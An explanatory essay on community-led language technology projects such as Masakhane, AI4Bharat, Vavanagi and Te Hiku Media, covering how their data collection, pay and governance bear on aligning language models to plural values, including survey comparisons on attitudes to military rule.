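# What community-led language technology projects teach about aligning AI models to plural values

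## What are these projects, and what is a plurally aligned model?

In community-led language technology projects, speakers of a language build their own datasets, speech tools and language models, usually because large technology companies serve that language badly or not at all. The speakers control the goals, the work and the data, so a project in which they only supply data does not count. A wider group of projects produces regional models, which companies, laboratories, states or communities build or adapt for one country, region or language group, and which their makers sometimes call sovereign models. Global models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Meta's Llama, are meant for users everywhere.

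These projects are relevant to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. People disagree about values, both within and between countries, so a model that serves all of them has to handle that disagreement.

Attitudes to military rule are a good example. In spring 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 24 countries whether military rule would be a good or bad way to govern their country. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of Indian respondents called it good, compared with 15% of Americans. Opinion also varied within countries. In India 26% called it bad, and in 16 of the 24 countries people with less education were more accepting of military rule than people with more.

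*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) put the question to language models and compared their answers with an older round of Pew's survey, in which 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans had called military rule good. Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam adapted for Hindi and nine other Indian languages, gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98%. Llama 3.1, a global model, gave it 99%. Only 63% of Americans had chosen "very bad", so the two models do not reproduce American opinion either. Plenty of people would want a model to answer this way. Majority support does not make military rule good, and a developer might train a model to favour elected government on purpose. But that is a decision about values, and somebody made it, deliberately or not, while building the model.

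### How developers make a language model

Building a language model begins with pre-training. The developer gathers a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Most of the model's knowledge of the world and many of the opinions it repeats come from this stage. The amount of text varies greatly between languages. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that mC4, a web corpus in 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

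Filtering adds to the imbalance. To get clean text, developers often train a small model on Wikipedia, calculate how improbable each web page is under that model, and throw out the most improbable pages. Filtering removes much of the text in minority dialects and small languages, either because the model was trained on too little of it or because the software that identifies languages fails to recognise it.

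A community has the least say over pre-training, if only because of the cost. One recent developer used 20 trillion tokens. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 232 papers on language models for the Global South and on models small enough for cheap devices. It found that the makers of most regional models avoid this expense by taking an existing base model and training it further on text in the languages they care about. The new model therefore starts with whatever the base model had already learned.

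The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset to change how it responds. The dataset typically pairs requests with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Volunteers can write these pairs by hand, so this is probably the easiest stage for a community to take part in. To save labour, many developers instead translate English examples or generate new ones with another model, and the resulting data may contain very little local content even though it is in the local language.

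Developers then usually train on preference data. An annotator, a person who labels or ranks text for a dataset, sees two responses to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score. Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines the odds that an annotator will prefer one response to the other, an assumption named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

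Suppose 70 annotators in 100 prefer response A and 30 prefer response B. An accurate reward model scores A above B by a gap that corresponds to odds of seven to three, so the size of the gap still reflects the minority's preference. Training the language model towards high scores can then erase that preference from its responses, because always giving A scores higher than giving A 70% of the time. How far the model moves in that direction depends on how tightly the developer constrains it to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and uses the same comparisons to train the language model directly, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. This method can also erase the minority's preference.

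The annotators may also be few. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University hired 28 for PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety.

A charter, or constitution, replaces many of these human comparisons with a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses the list to critique and rewrite its own responses, and a model also does the later scoring. Ziems and colleagues point out that this moves decisions away from the people who supply data and towards those who write the charter and instruct the judging model. Anthropic's original charter drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Google's AI principles, among other documents.

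Speakers could take part at any of these points. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect datasets, gives dialect communities a role in deciding what a dataset covers, how annotators label it, on what terms it is released and how to review harms. For a whole model, that role would include a say in what makes one response better than another and a chance to withhold the model from release. Communities seldom have this much influence. According to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), researchers often ask them for intensive annotation work without matching recognition, pay or influence over the resulting models. Fairer arrangements exist, but they require time and trust, which slows the work.

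### Three meanings of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment aims to make a model serve people who hold different and sometimes conflicting values. Its vocabulary comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, in which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that preference training fits a model to an average person and treats the variation between people as noise. They set out three things a pluralistic model might do instead. The question about military rule shows how much they differ.

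*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the span of ideas that the public finds acceptable. If asked whether military rule is a good way to govern, an Overton-pluralistic model would describe what supporters hope for, perhaps order and quick decisions, and what opponents fear, such as rulers whom nobody can vote out. "Reasonable" is hard to define. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it, and they let developers add restrictions, for example for safety. Support for military rule is easily common enough in India to meet the second criterion, but it is unclear whether the 15% support in the United States is enough. If the window is too wide, the model creates false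 balance by giving a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

*Steerable pluralism* means taking on a chosen perspective when a user or developer asks for it. The same model would argue for military rule from the perspective of an Indian who favours it, and against it from the perspective of a civil liberties lawyer. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, since few developers would want a model that can be steered into hate speech. Broad labels are also risky, because a model told only to answer "as an Indian" has to choose among the many views Indians hold and may fall back on a stereotype.

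*Distributional pluralism* means matching the spread of answers in a population. If the model were asked a hundred times on India's behalf, it would answer "good" about 72 times and "bad" about 26 times. For the United States, the counts would be about 15 and 83. A researcher needs this to simulate a survey, but it is much less suited to a person who asks once and wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues concede that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match.

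Sarvam-M fails this last standard badly on the military question, for both India and the United States. We can't infer much from the 98% about the other two standards, because the same model might still lay out both sides in a long answer, or argue for military rule on request.

A more recent survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), covers work up to October 2026. It separates the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose judgements define success. These could be the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group. The survey gives an example of why the choice matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group say yes but only 20% of the other. A model that swaps the groups' answers still gets the overall 50–50 split right, but is wrong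 by 60 percentage points about each group.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, 29 named both an aim and a real human population clearly enough to classify. Some appear more than once, so there are 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton. All four Overton entries use a whole population as their reference, which can mean a sample from a single country. None of the classified works tested coverage separately for different countries or for subgroups within a population, though a language community that is a minority in its country might want to know whether a model covers the range of its own members' views. Wu and Bodhwani's search rules were strict, and other reviewers might fill some of the gaps.

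Wu and Bodhwani also warn against treating cultural alignment as pluralism. A model that always answered "good" on India's behalf would reproduce the majority view there and misrepresent a quarter of the country.

### Who runs the projects

Several kinds of group build technology for under-served languages. Grassroots collectives bring together speakers and researchers without a parent institution, as Masakhane does for African languages. Indigenous institutions, such as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, build tools for a language they already work to keep alive. University laboratories direct their own research and recruit speakers for it, as AI4Bharat at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras does for Indian languages. States back national models, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus and the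 United Arab Emirates' Falcon models among its examples. Some companies recruit volunteers around the world, as Cohere did for its multilingual Aya models.

The type of organisation running a project is a poor guide to how much control speakers have over it. In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) propose a scale from 1 to 5 for rating that control. Vavanagi is a platform on which speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, collect translations and recordings, and Olewale belongs to the Hula community. A project's level depends on who started it, who shapes its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. The third column of the table gives the ratings by Olewale and colleagues of small data-gathering projects. The last column applies their criteria to one larger project of each kind.

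| Level | What speakers do | Languages of the rated projects | Larger projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give advice, for instance before launch | (none) | Apertus |
| 2 | Contribute data or feedback; outsiders plan and run the work | Aromanian, Khinalug | AI4Bharat, Aya |
| 3 | Lead the daily work, to an outside design | Meher and Woirata | (none) |
| 4 | Lead the work and reshape the goals of a project that began at least partly outside | Tsuut'ina, Ladin, Nafsan | Masakhane |
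| 5 | Start, design, run and govern the project | Hula | Te Hiku Media |

The placements in the last column are rough, and some could move by a level. AI4Bharat is a serious attempt at Level 2. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) describes how the laboratory created a speech dataset in 22 Indian languages. It wrote scenes for pairs of speakers to act out, tried them in a rural district and revised them, changing "hailing a cab" to arranging transport for cattle or food grains. It also paid people the daily wage of their district. The speakers improved the design, but the laboratory kept control of it. Masakhane is harder to place. Africans founded it and its members vote on its agendas, which suggests Level 5, but it spans dozens of languages, and the speakers of any one of them may be joining a project that others began.

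That difficulty affects the whole scale, because every level depends on where "outside" begins. The Hula have about 10,000 speakers and a WhatsApp community whose language group already had administrators, who became the platform's reviewers, so nobody has to argue about who is inside. An engineer in Chennai and a farmer in Kashmir are both Indian, but it is far from clear that the engineer is an insider to the farmer's language. A state may claim to act for all its citizens, but speakers do not always accept the claim. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on non-standard language and AI, notes that past discrimination has left speakers of non-standard language with less trust in public initiatives. Olewale and colleagues also expect the four answers to be correlated, so that a project begun by outsiders tends to stay under outside control. When the answers differ, for example in a company's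 project whose contributors keep their own data, a single number hides the most important information.

### Fluency, practices and values

Full control over a project doesn't determine what the finished model will be like. "Culturally aware" can mean at least three things. A model may be *fluent*, producing natural and correct text in the language. It may know a community's *practices*, meaning what people customarily do. Or its answers may agree with the community's *values*, meaning what people hold to be right or important. Agarwal and colleagues take the distinction between practices and values from the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They test practices with questions such as whether it was acceptable for a guest in India to start eating with the left hand, and values with questions such as how important God is in your life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

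A model can be fluent in a community's language without knowing its practices or reflecting its values. Agarwal and colleagues cite an Arabic model that linked prayer with drinking alcohol, and other models that translated Swahili phrases correctly but misjudged the feeling in them. Miranda and colleagues likewise treat a community's language and its norms as separate requirements. A model could also know a community's practices, such as its customs about the left hand, and still rank obedience, religion and personal freedom much as an American liberal would.

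A model can also describe a group's values accurately without expressing them in its own answers. It might report correctly that most Indians told Pew they favour military rule, then answer "very bad" when asked for its own view. Accurate information may be enough for steerable pluralism, provided the model uses it when asked, but distributional pluralism requires the model's own answers to change.

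None of the three settles who has authority over the model, and the word "regional" is misleading here because many regional models are not community-led. A company built Sarvam-M by further training a model from the French firm Mistral. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, three other models for Indian users, machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is harsher about the business as a whole, pointing out that the chip company NVIDIA calls multilingual models it has fine-tuned "sovereign" and that talk of preserving a culture can hide data labour that gives annotators little in return.

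The military-rule result for Sarvam-M is therefore evidence about one way of adapting a base model. It cannot show what would have happened if speakers had chosen the text, written the charter and judged the responses. There is little evidence about that, because the projects with the most community control have often not built a model whose opinions could be compared with a survey. Vavanagi's contributors, for example, have produced about 12,000 pairs of English and Hula sentences and plan to train a translation model and a speech recogniser, neither of which gives opinions.

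## Who supplies the text and speech, and what do they supply?

A developer who wants a model to work in Hula or Zulu first needs text or recordings, and for most languages the web holds very little of either. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the South African research group Data Science for Social Impact, puts the share of Common Crawl pages in any African language at 0.057%, or fewer than 6 in every 10,000. The archive has labels for only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, but better labelling would not increase the amount of text online.

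Projects have to find people to write, translate or speak the missing data. How a project recruits them largely determines whose language a tool can process, and for a chatbot it may also determine whose opinions its answers reflect. Masakhane let anyone join, AI4Bharat filled quotas district by district, the Hula project recruited from an existing chat group, and Cohere opened a website to volunteers everywhere.

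### Open membership

Masakhane grew out of the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. Its founders wanted Africans to build machine translation for African languages. There were hardly any African researchers in the field to recruit, so the group trained its own. At five major conferences in 2018, only 5 of 2,695 institutional affiliations were African. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group looked for participants at meet-ups and universities, and later through Twitter, conference workshops and the press. It set no entry requirements, and within about a year more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined.

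Members did not have fixed roles. Someone might join to translate school materials into a local language, work through the group's tutorials using free online computers, and later train translation models. Researchers from outside Africa could also join, and often became mentors. The group met weekly by video, published notes so that people who missed a meeting could keep up, and voted on its agendas. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents agreed that the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, though people who had stopped participating were presumably less likely to answer.

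Thirty-three members then produced 46 benchmarks, each a translation model with a score on a standard test that later researchers can try to beat. Most translate from English, into 39 African languages in all, and each member chose the languages that mattered to them. For training text they mostly relied on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications translated into many languages for missionary work, so in this first round the members supplied more skill and judgement than text.

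Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often asking family or friends for help. The translations came from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, so they tested the models on non-religious text. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, the Igbo model scored 35 on religious text. It scored 12 on the COVID-19 survey, where the reference was the volunteer's corrected version. A laboratory with no Igbo speakers would have had only the score of 35 and would have overestimated the model. Religious text could also lead to an underestimate, since the Yoruba model scored 39 on it and 86 on the survey.

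Dialect was one cause of the Igbo result. Igbo has many varieties, the training text mixed them, and the evaluator had to pick one, so a single volunteer's choice helped determine what counted as a mistake. Two people separately corrected the Hausa translations of the survey, and the scores derived from their corrections agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.56).

Some members created new text. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Nekoto and colleagues mention no wages for this work, but say people received training, contacts and authorship. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by the group, lists ∀, the logic symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community.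 The other names are in random order.

Masakhane now also gives grants. Its African Languages Hub made a first call for proposals in 2025, which drew 93 applicants from 22 countries and led to four grants, according to TechEconomy's news report *APPLY*. A second call, in January 2026, sought combined image, text and speech datasets for 40 languages, among other things, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026). The Hub then offered grants of up to $250,000 through LINGUA Africa, a larger programme it runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, for 26 awards. The winning projects include dialects and sign languages, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+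 African Languages* (2026).

The grants can pay for fieldwork that volunteers could not do in their spare time. They also change who takes part. Anybody with an internet connection could join the translation work in 2020, but the January 2026 call was open only to non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions with a presence in Africa. About one in 30 LINGUA Africa applicants succeeded. The speakers who record or write for a grantee will mostly deal with that organisation, so the number of grants is a poor guide to how much say those speakers have.

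### Quotas and fieldwork

AI4Bharat needed speech from all kinds of people in all 22 languages listed in the eighth schedule of India's constitution. A speech recogniser trained on young graduates in Chennai is unlikely to transcribe a 70-year-old farmer accurately, and open recruitment would have brought in too many young graduates.

The laboratory responded by setting minimums for each district's speakers, described in *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024). At least 15% had to come from each of four age bands, the oldest being 60 and over, and at least 15% from each of four education levels, starting with no schooling. At least 10% had to be manual workers, 10% office workers and 10% unemployed, and the numbers of men and women had to be balanced. Once a district had met the minimums, organisers could fill the remaining places with anyone.

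This is sampling by group. In a random sample, by contrast, every speaker has a known chance of selection, so a researcher can estimate what the whole population is like. A quota guarantees that older people are included, but they are the ones a recruiter could find and persuade. Such a sample is fine for teaching a machine to recognise older people's voices, but it would be a poor basis for distributional pluralism.

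AI4Bharat recruited speakers through several layers of people. For ten languages, mostly those spoken in regions with prosperous cities, it worked with commercial data-collection agencies. The agencies had little reach in remote areas, so for the other twelve AI4Bharat turned to language foundations, universities and independent fieldworkers. In each district these partners found one or two mobilisers, who had enough local influence to bring others in, and five to seven coordinators, typically young graduates who spoke the language. About half the coordinators were women, to make women more comfortable about recording. A coordinator stayed with each speaker for a session of one to four hours. AI4Bharat counted each session as half a day's work and paid the local half-day wage for it.

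The first pilot, in the southern city of Madurai, went badly. People suspected fraud, especially when organisers mentioned digital payments, and those who agreed to record were often too reserved to say much. They said almost nothing in response to prompts such as "talk about politics". AI4Bharat asked journalists to write better questions, and then linguists to simplify them, sometimes with ChatGPT's help. When it asked people in Madurai about a local attraction, nearly everyone described the same temple, so it added hints to steer them towards other places. A later pilot among Bengali and Santali speakers in rural West Bengal led to the change from hailing a cab to arranging transport for cattle. Some role-plays were specific to one district, such as a rice dealer and a customer in Palakkad discussing local varieties of rice.

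When the paper was written, the project had collected 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts and transcribed 1,639 of those hours. Only 9% of the speech was read aloud, and the rest was answers in the speakers' own words and telephone conversations. Collecting and transcribing it took 1,893 staff and local workers, about one for every nine speakers. The speech recogniser that AI4Bharat trained on the data was the first to handle all 22 languages, and it made fewer errors than models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in every language they had in common. The test recordings came from the same collection as its training data, which gave it an advantage.

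Quotas also gave people a reason to cheat. Staff who listened to the recordings found voices that did not match the stated age or sex, one person appearing under several names, and several people sharing one name. Some were honest mistakes, and others were attempts to meet the quotas. AI4Bharat began asking each speaker for a short identification video. Women who did not want to record one could have a live call with a female staff member instead. Some coordinators, keen to help, had written out whole answers for speakers to read.

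The same central team, with three to five experts per language, decided which recordings to accept. Its list of faults included background noise, long pauses, off-topic answers, factual inaccuracy and "objectionable content". These decisions hardly matter for a speech recogniser, but if a developer later used the transcripts to train a chatbot, they would affect which opinions and beliefs the chatbot learns from.

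Dialect raised a similar problem. Hindi speakers often say "muje" for a word that textbooks spell "mujhe", and many transcribers felt that typing what they heard betrayed the written language. AI4Bharat settled on two transcripts, one exactly as spoken and one in standard spelling. Even in the standard version, transcribers may not replace a dialect word with a different standard word, so a speaker's "aho" (yes) does not become "haan".

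### An existing community

Olewale and colleagues trace the Hula project to the language group of the Hula WhatsApp community, whose members were discussing a slow Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. That required a body of Hula text. A member with a technical background, though not in web development, then built the Vavanagi platform with the help of AI coding tools. The technology has cost less than $20 in total.

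An administrator uploads English sentences, and translators from the WhatsApp group translate them into Hula, in writing or as a recording. Four reviewers, in a process led by elders, check each translation for clarity, consistency and cultural appropriateness. They comment on any problems, and the translator or another reviewer submits a better version. The 77 translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. Their 12,124 sentence pairs contain 9,556 different Hula words. Reviewers approved 91% of translations at the first attempt, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers and translators agree about quality. The median sentence was also only eight words long, which left less room for disagreement.

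Translators earn 0.10 kina per sentence, about two US cents, from a prize pool funded by Hula people in the towns, who donate between 10 and 100 kina each. These donors tend to have more cash and use the language less than people in the village, who do most of the translating. At the current rate, the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina, which a dozen donations of 100 kina could cover.

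Despite the community's control, the translators supply Hula wording for English sentences, so the choice of sentences limits how much of Hula life gets into the data. Olewale and colleagues list oral histories, place names, songs and traditional knowledge as future work. But reviewers did notice many loanwords in the translations from Tok Pisin, the national lingua franca, such as *ketolo* for kettle, and took them as evidence of how speech in the village is changing. Translators also suggested that the platform accept more than one Hula version of a sentence, which would keep variation that a single approved answer leaves out.

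### Speakers do not always supply culture

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tried to collect original writing in dozens of languages at once. Its Aya dataset consists of request-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning. Anyone fluent in a language could register on the website, write new pairs, improve existing ones and rate other people's work. Volunteers earned two points for a new pair and up to three for revising one, and a leaderboard showed daily, weekly and overall scores.

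*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages. The work was very unevenly spread. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages the five most active people produced everything. One volunteer did all the work in Zulu, which has nearly 28 million speakers, and the same was true of Sindhi. A model trained on this data to answer in Zulu learns from one person's style and idea of a good answer.

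Cohere's guidelines encouraged people to write about their own culture, literature, history and region, but some of the questions in Aya were generic, such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?". *CARE* (2025) describes how its researchers, who needed cultural material for a training experiment, went through three of Aya's languages by hand and removed such questions.

| Language | Pairs in Aya | Culturally relevant pairs | Share |
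|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14,210 | 457 | 3% |
| Chinese | 4,909 | 1,324 | 27% |
| Japanese | 3,264 | 600 | 18% |

Arabic had the most pairs and the fewest relevant ones. CIDAR, another Arabic dataset written by people, was not much better, with 162 relevant pairs out of about 2,000.

Most of the generic questions probably came from the volunteers themselves, not from translated English material. Cohere did give volunteers machine-translated and other existing examples to improve, but edits of these make up only about 11% of Aya as a whole. One very active contributor may account for part of the Arabic figure. Singh and colleagues mention a person who submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic by pasting in the start of a text as the request and the rest as the answer. They do not say how many were in Arabic.

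The incentives seem to me a likelier explanation, or at least a more general one. A pair about octopuses earned the same two points as a pair about wedding customs and took less thought. Halfway through the project, Cohere added a quality score and urged people to expand short answers into full sentences, and answers promptly got longer. People responded to what the organisers measured, which did not include cultural content. The organisers of IndicVoices, by contrast, put local subjects into their questions and kept revising the questions until people had something to say.

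The Arabic data is still useful despite the low count. Arabic speakers want to know about octopuses too, and a model needs ordinary questions to become fluent. The count also depends on what the researchers regarded as cultural. A question about how to settle a family quarrel could reflect many of the writer's values without mentioning any custom. Even so, a developer can't assume that data has local content just because local people wrote it.

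### Who is missing

Every recruitment method reaches some people more easily than others. The gaps listed in the table's third column are partly inferred from how each project worked.

| Project | Easiest to reach | Likely to be missing | What organisers did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane (2020) | People online with an interest in research | People offline, or without English or French | Tutorials, no entry requirements, open notes |
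| IndicVoices | People whom local mobilisers know | Speakers living where another language dominates | Quotas, home visits, tasks that need no reading |
| Vavanagi | WhatsApp members who read English | Elders who rarely write Hula | Voice recording, with a voice-only route planned |
| Aya | Younger people and men with internet access | Older people, and whole languages with few volunteers | A mobile site, simpler sign-in, outreach |

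Almost every project has trouble including older people. More than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were between 18 and 35. AI4Bharat struggled to find people over 60, even with a quota, until it began visiting old people's homes, senior citizens' clubs and private houses. In Jammu, older Dogri speakers were then among the keenest contributors because they wanted to pass the language on. In Manipur, the organisers rewrote prompts in Roman letters for older people who could not read the local script. Vavanagi plans to let elders speak and have a second person type, since the most fluent speakers are often the least used to writing.

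Women are underrepresented for different reasons. They made up 28.5% of Aya's registered users, and Javed and colleagues found that women in rural West Bengal were reluctant to take part. Chenai Chair, who directs Masakhane's Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research organisation, that patriarchal norms can keep women away from the places and platforms where projects collect data. Chair advises projects to negotiate, which includes talking to the chief or village head who approves the work. This may be unavoidable, but it gives more influence to people who already have it. In *COACT*, a guide to building language technology with communities, Petti, Claus and colleagues warn that projects often end up dealing with intermediaries instead of the people most affected, and that the word "community" can hide a group's internal differences and power structures.

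Poverty is harder to deal with than age because IndicVoices had no quota for income. Education and occupation are rough substitutes. The project recorded some speech over an ordinary telephone line to represent people without smartphones. These recordings help the recogniser handle the sound of a cheap phone, but the speakers may well have owned smartphones, since most speakers also used an Android app on their own phone. City professionals were also hard to recruit because they were busy and not very interested.

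The dialects a project captures depend on where it finds speakers. AI4Bharat aimed to cover 60–80% of the districts where each language is the main one, which should capture many regional accents. It skipped about 40% of districts for Hindi and Urdu because of its budget, and for every language it left out places where only a minority speaks that language. In Aya, only 6.6% of users reported a dialect.

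Emigrants are probably over-represented in projects that recruit online, since they are more likely to have a good connection and to read the English instructions. There are few solid figures to confirm this. Aya's map shows where its users live, but that is weak evidence of how long an Arabic or Somali speaker has been away. The Hula project suggests that the balance can be changed. Its urban members could easily have dominated an online platform, but they mostly supply the money, and the villagers translate.

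### Volunteers and wages

Radiya-Dixit and Bogen argue that contributing data is labour and that organisers should pay for it. They say unpaid crowdsourcing tends to overlook minority voices and to consult people without giving them a lasting part in the project. They add that authorship should not replace a wage. Pay also affects who takes part. A person who lives on daily earnings cannot give away four hours, so an unpaid project selects people who can. Unpaid work is even harder to defend when a company benefits. Chair asks whether the people who provide language data are the ones building the technology, and suspects that much of the new interest in African languages is about access to markets.

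One argument for relying on volunteers is that paying speakers is expensive. AI4Bharat wanted four or five times as many speakers per district but could not afford them, because it would have had to pay even someone who spoke for five minutes half a day's wage. Payment can also attract people who use false identities and arouse suspicion, as it did in India. Volunteers may also gain opportunities that paid annotators seldom get, as Masakhane's members did when they learned to do research and chose their own problems.

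A weakness of relying on goodwill is that people leave. The average Aya contributor was active for five days. Singh and colleagues suggest that some regions may have contributed much less than others because of the time people had to give up, their beliefs about sharing data, and doubts about whether current technology serves their language.

The Paraguayan media organisation El Surti collects recordings of spoken Guaraní, an Indigenous language with nearly seven million speakers, for Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated recordings. Valdez Sanabria and Auyanet write in *Guarani AI* that recording sentences can be slow and tedious and can even feel extractive. The benefits are indirect and may take years to arrive, so the promise of better technology is a weak motive on its own for people to keep contributing.

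El Surti therefore turned the work into *mingas*, the region's traditional gatherings for collective labour, where contributors recorded together. It trained local facilitators, who went on to hold mingas in their own areas, including one 320 kilometres from the capital, where contributors received a copy of El Surti's print magazine. According to Valdez Sanabria and Auyanet, a sense of belonging motivated people, and the organisers now also want to offer them something to learn. Facilitators could also help the many Guaraní speakers who are uncomfortable with written text, which Common Voice relies on.

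The organisers wrote this account for a funder's series, and they do not compare the number or variety of recordings from mingas with those from people working alone. Their account is still plausible, and it fits the enthusiasm of the older Dogri speakers. But belonging, though a reason to take part, does not pay for a lost day's work. Vavanagi tries to provide both belonging and pay through its prize pool, although two cents a sentence is closer to a token of thanks than a wage.

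## Who decides how a community's language data is used?

A speaker who records a story for a radio programme cannot foresee every later use of the recording. Somebody may train a speech recogniser on it, and somebody else may use the recogniser to caption school videos or transcribe tapped phone calls. Data sovereignty is a people's authority to decide how its data is used. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, has made one of the best-known attempts to exercise it. Te Hiku belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) and regards itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner.

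### Thirty years of recordings

Te Hiku's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), traces the archive to the station's founding in 1990. Staff set up tape recorders, and later video cameras, at community meetings. One programme interviewed elders who were native speakers, mainly so listeners could hear how people in the region talked. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station towards digital technology. The next year the station opened an online archive, which was important because 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the far north. Transcribing the interviews by hand was slow, so in 2018 the station got public funding to teach computers the language.

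The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that Te Hiku's models use only material that people contributed with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership of it. "Full consent" needs some interpretation, because an elder interviewed in the 1990s could hardly have agreed to the training of a neural network, and many of the elders have since died. Te Hiku seems to rely on a more collective kind of consent. Its staff consider a speaker's genealogy and relationship with the station, trustees represent the five iwi, and the 2013 meeting gave elders a say in the general direction. This may be a better guide to a speaker's wishes than a form signed decades ago, but it depends on trust in the people who interpret those wishes now.

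### An accurate model that was not ready

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the team adopted a newer model design and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku, put the accuracy at 92% in a joint announcement with the public broadcaster Radio New Zealand (RNZ), *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (RNZ, 2024). He also said that Te Hiku's tools handle Māori better than those of the big technology companies. Te Hiku built its own test set, so these figures are hard to compare with other developers' results.

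Te Hiku does not release a model on its error rate alone. Leoni and colleagues describe a version that lowered the error rate and largely fixed a known fault, the loss of text when a second person began to speak. However, it misspelled some words spoken with a regional pronunciation that earlier versions had transcribed correctly. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), although the spelling stays the same. The new version sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense at the start of a sentence.

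The language specialists were willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because either word could give a grammatical sentence, but not one that failed on the speech of the five iwi. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem by strengthening the link between the "h" sound and the letter "h". It added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the spelling well enough for release and lowered the error rate further.

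An error rate counts both mistakes equally. A company with customers across New Zealand might reasonably have released the earlier version, since it was better on average. Te Hiku's specialists could stop its release because they had authority over it as well as knowledge of the dialect.

### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media sets terms for outsiders through its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under this stewardship licence, a community guardian decides who may use data or a model, and for what. The terms differ between tools. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription website, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other software uses the speech models, and a third version covers Rongo, a pronunciation app.

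| Tool | Who is guardian of a user's data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kaituhi | The person or group that uploads it | No building of Māori datasets or language models |
| Papa Reo API | The person or group that submits it | The user's intentions must fit Māori customs and values |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, once the user chooses to share a recording | Te Hiku may use it to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation |

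The Papa Reo licence forbids surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Anyone who wants access has to sign a legally binding agreement not to do any of these things.
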